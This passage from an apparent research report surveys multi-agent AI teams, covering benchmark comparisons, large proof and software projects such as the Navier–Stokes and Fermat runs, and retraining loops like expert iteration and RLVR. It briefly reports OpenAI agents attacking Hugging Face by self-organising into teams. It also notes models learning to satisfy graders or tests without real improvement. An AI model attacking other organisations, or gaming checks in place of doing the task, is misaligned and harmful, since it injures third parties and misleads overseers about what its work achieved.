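| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
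| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, hard tasks (software) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, eight hires raised the score from 23.8% to 39.0%, but one agent with the same number of tokens reached 38.8%. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, longer thinking by one agent achieved about four fifths of the combined gain. The eight separate agents came within a point of the organisation on average. Most of the organisation's gain therefore came from more computation. It did best on JobBench, where it beat longer thinking by 4 points and separate agents by nearly 12, presumably because that work divides into parts that then have to be combined.

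The organisation's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues timed each run by replaying its logs at fixed processing speeds, a method from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that removes delays caused by busy servers. The eight-hire organisation needed 48 minutes for an olympiad problem, while the single agent with the same number of tokens needed 132 minutes. Across 12 benchmarks, the organisation took about a third as long as the single agent. It took just over half as long as the eight separate agents, because they had to wait for the slowest attempt to finish and then for a copy to read all eight. A threefold speedup would let a lab collect solutions faster between rounds of retraining, but a single agent could find most of them given enough time.

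Extra thinking helped this single agent much more than six extra hours helped the Qwen agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Avalon's solo agent usually stopped early when left to itself, whereas the Qwen agent had already spent six hours improving its submission. Extra time probably helps most at the beginning, and a team becomes more useful once a single agent has stopped making progress.

### Whether managing is a learnable skill

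The same setup lowered the scores of two models that hadn't been trained to use it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super started from the same base model as Avalon but had different later training. With eight hires, it scored lower than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average over all 16 fell by 2.7 points. Inkling Small, a larger model, also scored lower on 12, and its average fell by 5.2 points. Avalon scored higher on 12, and its average rose by 3.6 points. Zarov and colleagues caution that the other two models may not have known how to use the tools for hiring and messaging, but even in that case Avalon's training would account for the difference.

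Avalon's organisations changed how they worked during training. In software projects, the share of opening plans that split the program into components fell from 71% to 36%. More plans assigned the main code to one agent and testing and review to others, and the share of hires titled lead engineer rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads did about twice as much of the actual work as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, against 31% for the rest. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed a colleague's work also rose, from 40% at the start of training to 67% by the end.

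This helps to explain why the managed Qwen teams failed. A manager stood between the workers, who could not see one another's discoveries. In Avalon's organisations, specialists could access the lead's work directly, and the chief executive read it too. The Qwen experiment removed the forum and added a manager at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from bad management and how much from workers being unable to see one another's discoveries.

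Other tests also suggest that models differ in how well they manage work. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gives an agent up to twenty tasks that arrive over time and compares its success rate with its rate when it does the same kinds of task one by one. With twenty tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell 13 points, from 75.5% to 62.5%, while the rates of four other systems fell by between 15.7 and 22.7 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went back to doing one task at a time in every run and never started 48% of its tasks, whereas Opus 5 started all of them. Good management of this kind may not require much judgement, though, because a fixed rule for how many tasks to run at once did nearly as well as letting the agent decide.

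Models may also fail to delegate when they could. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 could start extra copies of itself to work on programming tasks, but it started fewer than two per task on average in every set-up. It scored 0.49 to 0.51 alone and 0.50 to 0.56 with the option of a team, at up to about twice the cost. Because it started so few copies, the test provides little evidence of what a well-used team could do.

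So a model can apparently learn to manage a few copies, but there is little evidence beyond that. Avalon never had more than eight specialists, and on olympiad proofs it did worse with eight than with two or four. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the best organisation had four hires and finished only 1.3 points above the single agent. The eight-hire organisation finished slightly below it. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. That share grew much more slowly than it would have if everyone had talked to everyone else, but it still means that each new specialist adds less than a full worker.

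### How much time teams save

Several experiments measure speed directly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested how speed depends on how much of the work can be divided, by giving teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming jobs. In the most parallel sets, 18 of the jobs were independent of one another, while in the most serial, 16 were linked by dependencies. The paper compares the results with Amdahl's law, the limit on parallel work that Lambert cites. Under that law, five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when nine tenths of the work can be divided, and at most 1.2 times as fast when one fifth can.

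The law worked well as an upper bound. Teams gained the most on parallel sets and almost nothing on serial ones, and even on parallel sets most fell short of the limit. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median speedup over all the runs was 1.36. When the agents divided the jobs among themselves, it was 0.88, slower than one agent alone. These agents overwrote one another's files or tried to write a function before a teammate had written the ones it depended on. The median number of failed tests was 19 for self-organised teams and 4 for teams with assigned jobs. But self-organised teams coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work.

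Assigned work beat free collaboration in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, whereas forum teams beat managed ones in Wang and colleagues' Qwen experiment. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents edited the same files, and the researchers already knew how to divide the work. Wang and colleagues' agents each built a complete solution on a separate computer, so they could not damage one another's work, and any of them could use a good idea from the forum. Nobody could have said in advance which idea to assign to which agent. Open research problems are more like the Qwen task at the beginning and more like the shared-file task once there is a plan.

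A time limit can also make faster systems look more capable. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents control groups of robot arms. Within six hours, three kinds of agent team each completed 22 or 23 tasks, while a single agent completed 14. Part of this difference comes from the time limit, because the teams were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on tasks that both they and the single agent completed. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and a team with a hierarchy 5.5 hours. A physical job with many arms is close to the ideal case for teams, since the arms can move at the same time.

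The case for using teams of agents is weaker in software, at least with current arrangements. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a software benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. The difference in score was larger than chance could easily explain only for Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that paying for higher reasoning effort may be a good alternative. That agrees with the Avalon result, in which one agent got most of the organisation's gain by thinking for longer.

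Teams also use a lot of compute when their members have to wait for one another. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, teams with assigned jobs used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on serial sets and were on average only 1.13 times as fast. A lab running the cycle of copying and retraining has to weigh using those extra tokens on teams against using them for more separate attempts on other problems.

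### Why some tasks gain and others lose

The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025), tested five ways of organising agents across 260 configurations. Working together produced large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. According to a summary by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams tend to help when a task divides into parts but can do harm when each step depends on the one before, because messages take up resources and coordination errors build up.

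In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) offer a theory of these losses. They ask when a team beats a single agent with the same total budget, and they name three constraints: copies share errors, messages lose information, and a manager can read only as much as its context window holds. A manager with a million-token window, for example, can read at most fifty reports of 20,000 tokens each. A larger team therefore needs layers of managers, and each layer can lose more information.

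In a simple model, each worker judges correctly whether an idea is promising 55% of the time, and every manager takes the majority view of three independent reports. The first layer of managers is then right 57.5% of the time, and each further layer does better. But if managers misread one report in five, the first layer is right only 54.5% of the time, less often than the workers themselves, and each further layer falls closer to 50%. When workers are only slightly better than chance, as here, adding layers improves accuracy if managers misread fewer than one report in six and reduces it if they misread more. If the copies share errors, the organisation can tolerate less misreading, because three copies with the same mistaken view provide no more evidence than one.

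Liu, Kong and Pei tested these predictions only in simulations, although they argue that the same constraints explain the main failures in Kim and colleagues' data, including that teams add little where a single agent already does well. The theory also describes managers who have to trust the reports they receive. Managers in formal mathematics do not have to, because a lemma that Lean has accepted stays correct however many agents pass it on.

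## What the largest multi-agent projects show

The controlled tests used at most about a hundred agents working for half a day. AI companies have run teams ten to a hundred times larger on single projects, mostly in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check every piece of the work. The results go far beyond anything in the controlled tests. But these projects were expensive, and none was repeated with fewer agents or an older model, so it is hard to tell why they succeeded.

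### The Navier–Stokes run, step by step

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The main one, for a fluid of constant density, is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to whoever could settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, in which the speed grows without bound within a finite time.

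The official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them settles the prize question. Versions A and B state that without an outside force, the motion always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like a wallpaper pattern. Versions C and D state that in the same two settings, some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. Because C and D allow a force, proving either one does not refute A or B.

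OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems. They divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Each agent could exchange messages with others in its group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received C and D, so the researchers did not have to guess the answer in advance.

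They also gave the system some problems they considered easier, including the same question about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a frictionless fluid can develop a singularity even with no outside force. The result surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now their best prospect. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts.

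The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, they switched the agents to it. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received some of the pooled ideas. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

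The 10,000 agents probably did not all work on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so the agents that built on it had at most about 38 hours left.

Their proof establishes versions C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. A vortex forms and spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. In principle, a mathematician can choose almost any motion that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In the agents' vortex, the other terms of the equation grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force, the subject of versions A and B.

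Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that the two were using a particular method. OpenAI denies having seen their work and acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. However, it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

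### What could explain the success

The simplest explanation is that the model was much better than its predecessors. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, favours this explanation. According to Understanding AI, he would give less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents. Brown has little reason to play down his own speciality, although his answer also promotes OpenAI's next model.

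Brown measures AI models' progress in mathematics by how long a human mathematician would need for the problems they can solve. That time has risen about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school word problems to 100 minutes for olympiad problems. From this trend he expected a Millennium problem to be solved around 2028, according to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of his interview with Patel. The proof came about two years earlier than he expected. A sudden improvement in the model would explain this, but so might the use of a team of 10,000 agents, which nobody had tried on the earlier problems.

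Copies were certainly necessary for speed. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, calculated that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to produce that many. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would need 41 years. Brown told Patel that models do better the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Many agents can think in parallel, but this is less efficient because no single agent has all the thinking in its context window.

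OpenAI may not have needed so many agents. Brown had no evidence that the proof required 10,000 and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents costs so much. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI summarises, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up when they had more time. If large research problems follow the same pattern, far fewer than 10,000 agents could have found the proof, but they would have taken longer.

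The agents also seem to have done most of their thinking separately. They sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, which is about the length of a short novel. Communication may still have been important, since one good message can redirect a whole group.

In the Navier–Stokes run, people made several of the decisions that a managing AI would make in the argument about copies. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, added the easier ones, noticed what the Euler result implied, moved the agents, and decided which problem should get 10,000 of them and when to pool ideas. The rumour also helped by suggesting that such problems were within reach, although it was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem, which carries no prize. Agents can handle some of the organising themselves. In July 2026, when OpenAI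 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of them formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

With the Euler solution, a solved problem helped the system solve a harder one within days, much as the cycle of copying and retraining requires. But the agents received the solution in their prompts, and OpenAI does not report having trained the newer version of the model on the agents' own results. The run is therefore good evidence that solutions can build on one another, but it did not test whether retraining on them makes a model better.

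The agents also had human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities, they combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, called layers, into a new solution that has a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not meet the prize's requirements. According to Quanta, both OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on this approach and added a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of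 the story.

### Why one run cannot divide the credit

All of these causes were present at once. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by a single agent, or by a similar team with an older model or without the Euler solution. The success therefore shows that the causes were enough together, but not which of them were necessary.

Percentages of credit can also mislead when several causes are all necessary. Suppose the proof needed both the new model and the Euler solution. Removing either would have left OpenAI without a proof, so either could be given all of the credit. Brown's "10%" is best read as a judgement that the model would have found the proof with far fewer copies. OpenAI could test this by running teams of 1, 100 and 1,000 agents with the same model, prompts and stored copy of the internet. Researchers elsewhere would find this harder to test, because the proof is now public and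 later models may have been trained on it.

OpenAI started on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, more than half of them on work other than Navier–Stokes. The lack of other announced solutions is weak evidence of failure, because the researchers withdrew most of the agents on that other work early, but a company can choose which of its attempts to announce.

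Two smaller efforts give a rough idea of how much computation such discoveries need. The new model settled the Euler question, a well-known open problem, with about a hundredth as many agents. In August 2026 an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems, using tokens that OpenAI estimated would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that rate $2,000 buys 40 million tokens, and the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own estimate was in the "millions of dollars".

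So a strong model can solve some open problems on a budget about three thousand times smaller than the one for Navier–Stokes. This supports Brown's view that the model matters most, but does not establish it for the hardest problems. None of Astra's ten was a Millennium problem, and they may have needed a smaller budget because they were easier.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic has produced two Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem with teams of very different sizes, which is the closest these large projects come to a comparison. Both teams were translating a known proof, so neither had to find the main ideas.

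The first run started on August 7, 2026 and took about 11 days. In several earlier attempts that failed, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, so an agent can see what to attempt next without remembering the whole project. It also attaches a description in ordinary language to each statement, so agents can search for results to reuse.

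Anthropic doesn't mention a change of model between the failed attempts and the successful one. If the model stayed the same, better shared records made the difference, which supports the claim that poor memory and goal tracking can hold back a capable system. Peng also gave occasional instructions, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

According to iXBT, Anthropic used a thousand agents for the second run, in the autumn, and changed almost everything else.

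| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Ordinary programming tools and a database that the lead agent set up |
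| Human direction | Occasional instructions | Almost none |

The second team also had a better starting point. Anthropic gave it an outline of the classical approach, the necessary definitions, 47 lemmas from the first run, and a list of 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem itself.

The second run was about nine times as fast because its agents together wrote about three times as many tokens per hour and needed a third as many tokens in total. Having more agents can explain the higher rate, but probably not the lower total, since adding agents usually increases the total number of tokens. The reduction more likely came from the newer model, the reused lemmas and the clearer plan.

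So a team at least ten times as large wrote only three times as fast. Some of the thousand agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for a task they could do.

In the second run, a lead agent managed 999 helpers. It began by assigning 16 or 17 of them to each statement. After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements, and the helpers had judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead put those aside and moved nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. It then returned to the hard ones. Over time, helpers increasingly created and took on subtasks without waiting for orders.

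The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof depends on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. With nearly everything else done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They kept splitting the work until each piece was small enough, producing a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They proved the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later.

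This is much better evidence that a model can manage a large team than anything from the controlled tests, where the trained organisation never had more than eight specialists. The lead revised a plan that was too ambitious, and the team finished a part that one member had nearly given up on. But a known proof is unusually easy to divide. Mathematicians had already worked out the main steps, each subtask had an exact statement, and Lean rejected any piece that was wrong. On an open problem, the manager also has to work out which intermediate statements are true and whether they would help.

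Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to translate the proof into Lean, made a similar distinction after the first run. He says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what this kind of translation can now do.

### An operating system in eight days

Anthropic's largest published software project used the same approach in a field without proofs. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and revised code for eight days without stopping. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, the system starts up on a laptop. It has its own kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), permanent file storage, windows, a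 login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an earlier project in which a much smaller team of 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 worth of tokens to produce 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build Linux 6.9, an operating system with a very large code base, for three families of processor.

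The operating-system project is good evidence that agents can keep track of a goal. For eight days, more than a thousand agents kept their parts of the system compatible enough to run together, which the early agents of 2023 could not have done for an hour. The project is weaker evidence of new reasoning, because the agents had a well-known design to follow. Engineers have built many operating systems, and textbooks explain how to divide one into a kernel, drivers and a file system.

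The quality of the result is also harder to judge. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, but an operating system can start up correctly and still lose files under heavy use or contain security holes. Carlini's compiler was tested more strictly, because Linux contains a lot of code that a faulty compiler would fail to build, but a successful build does not guarantee that every program the compiler produces will run correctly. A company that wanted to retrain a model on projects like these would have to score them with tests that cover only part of what makes software good, and the model would learn to pass those tests whether or not the software improved in other ways.

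## Whether retraining on solved problems adds new ability

If a team of agents solves a problem that a single agent almost never solves, the underlying model improves only if developers train it on the solution. They can then start the next search from the improved model. In board games, this loop of search, checking and training has taken programs from random moves to superhuman play. Researchers disagree about whether it gives language models new reasoning abilities or only makes them reliable at what they could already do occasionally.

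### From board games to language models

In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described the loop, which they called expert iteration, and tested it on the board game Hex. A neural network suggested moves quickly, and a slower search used the suggestions to look ahead and choose better moves. The researchers then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen. The same amount of search found even better moves when it used the improved network.

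DeepMind used the same idea in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which it also presented in 2017. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games, and became superhuman at all three within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much its network learned from search. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had used a great deal of search to beat the European Go champion two years earlier. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185.

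Paul Christiano extended the idea to questions that have no rules or winner. In his original version of iterated distillation and amplification, a method that also appears in *AI 2027*, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to many copies of a model. Developers then train the next model to give the combined answer directly. Christiano proposed this as a way to keep AI under human guidance as it became more capable. His method is the closest precursor to the argument about copies and retraining, but the later argument relies on a verifier instead of a person's judgement.

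STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, applied the loop to written reasoning. A language model wrote out its reasoning on each question, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if the model had produced it without help. Without this step, the model would have learned nothing from the questions it got wrong.

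In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the loop works on a large model with no human examples of reasoning. Its model, R1-Zero, started out trained only to predict text. Further training raised its score on AIME 2024, an American high school math competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, a figure listed in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that R1-Zero's reasoning habits emerged during training without being programmed in.

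### AlphaProof and training on variants

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applies the AlphaZero method to formal mathematics. A network with 3 billion weights takes the current state of a Lean proof as input, generates possible next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search algorithm tries these steps in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches.

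A system that learns mathematics needs many different problems, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. To supply AlphaProof with problems, a language model translated about a million of them from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslated problems were still useful because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. The main training used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

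Increasing AlphaProof's search from two minutes to twelve hours of chip time per problem raised its success rate by more than ten percentage points on two sets of competition problems. For the hardest problems, DeepMind added a second round of training, in which AlphaProof generated variants of the problem it was stuck on, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those. This solved another 15% of the problems, but it could take hundreds of days of chip time for each one. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

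*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies similar training to open problems. A language model keeps training on its own attempts at a single problem, which costs a few hundred dollars. The method set records on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly one can split a set of whole numbers, and produced a GPU program up to twice as fast as the previous best. Because the goal is one excellent solution, the training need not make the model better at other problems, but the cycle of copying and retraining requires that broader improvement.

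### From one chance in 10,000 to one in 100

Suppose that one attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, 1,000 copies trying once each have about a 10% chance of solving it at least once, and 10,000 copies have about a 63% chance. Suppose the developers then train on a successful attempt, and the chance per attempt rises to 1 in 100. Now 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success and 500 attempts have a 99% chance, so the problem no longer needs thousands of copies.

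| Chance of success per attempt | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The cycle continues only if training on a solved problem also helps with the harder problems in the first row. If it makes success on them a hundred times as likely, they move to the second row, and the same 10,000 copies can probably solve them in the next round. Otherwise they stay in the first row, and the developers have spent money training the model on a solution they already had.

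The example assumes that every attempt has the same small, independent chance of success. But 1 in 10,000 might be the average success rate over a hundred problems, where the model solves one problem in 1% of its attempts and never solves the other 99. Ten thousand copies would then solve only that one problem, instead of about 63 of the hundred.

It also assumes a sound verifier. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct, and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a thousand. It will then accept about ten bad attempts for every good one, so the model will learn mostly from mistakes. The verifier has to be more reliable when correct attempts are rarer. Lean is reliable enough for this, but many software tests are not.

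The assumption that gains carry over to new problems is the hardest to defend. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the whole set twenty times. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the field's name for this kind of training.) During the first five passes, the model improved on both the training problems and unseen ones. After that, its success rate rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but stayed at about 72% on unseen ones.

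### When every attempt gets the same score

Group relative policy optimization scores each attempt against the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a success. That success would have a strong effect, because a single success among seven failures gets a weight of about +2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38.

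The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds, which is usually harmless because the model has little left to learn from that problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), though, a model practised on a single problem until it almost always got it right. It still made occasional mistakes because the training also rewarded varied output. A lone failure among successes gets a weight of −2.65, so these mistakes allowed training to continue. Practising on one or a few problems significantly improved the model's mathematics. One problem cannot contain much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

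Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary training ignores the problems a model most needs to learn from. STaR gets around this by revealing the answer, and AlphaProof by practising on easier variants. In the argument about copies, a large team provides the first success. But if that success took 10,000 agents and several days, the record of their work would look very different from one agent's attempt. Developers would have to turn it into an example that a single copy could imitate, much as Christiano's distillation step does.

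### The pass@k dispute

Researchers test whether training adds ability by giving many attempts at each problem to both the trained model and the base model, which is the model before this training. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes solutions the base model could already find more likely, the trained model should do better at pass@1, but the base model should catch up when k is large.

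Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models solved fewer problems than their trained versions when both had few attempts at each problem, but more when both had many. They compared several families of open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version.

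A model can guess the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the base model rarely solved. The model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems that it solved in less than 5% of its attempts. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

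Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt but reduce the share of problems it solves when given many attempts at each. For example, if a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%, the average success rate rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 96% of them on average and the trained model only 51%, because the trained model very rarely solves the second problem.

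Each round of training may remove some of the rare successes that the next round of search depends on, which is a more serious threat to the cycle than a lack of new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes separate training methods for preserving rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones. Most of the advantage of the paper's method comes from preserving solutions the base model could already find. The evidence comes from one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

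The dispute also depends on k, the number of attempts each model gets. In the example with 10,000 copies, the base model would solve the problem within 256 attempts only 2.5% of the time, compared with 92% for the trained model. Testing at k = 256 would usually suggest that training had added a new ability, and for a lab that can run only a few hundred attempts, it has. Testing at k = 100,000 would show that both models could solve the problem.

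### Longer training, larger models and outside help

In the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, NVIDIA researchers argued that longer, carefully controlled training does let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They called their method ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning.

Small experiments from 2026 support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion weights first learned mostly to put its answer where the grading software checked for it. The share of responses both correct and properly formatted rose from 5% to 17.5%. The researchers got a similar gain without training by strengthening a few formatting-related patterns inside the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that training improved arithmetic by changing which outputs a model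 was more likely to produce, without changing how the model internally represents errors in its reasoning.

When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, however, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. They also examined 29 problems that a related model solved on its first try only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But these were school word problems, and the base model already solved them in 23.5% of its attempts, so they were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

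Chen and colleagues tracked problems that their base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable, so the overall score still fell. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6% on two difficult benchmarks, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

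The researchers traced the losses to continued practice on problems the model could already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further practice cannot raise pass@256 but still makes the model's output less varied. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They could train on these failures because they gave each one a fixed penalty instead of comparing it with the group average. The penalty makes the failed approaches less likely and leaves more probability for others.

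Their final method gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30, while the common group method lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the final method's pass@256 was within half a percentage point of the base model's, so it mainly prevented losses there.

Some apparent discoveries may also be luck. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues analyze this sampling noise, but no finite number of failures can prove that a model's chance was zero.

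Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains by adding help from a teacher. They sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then trained it in the usual way. The table shows pass@256 on AIME 2024 for five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

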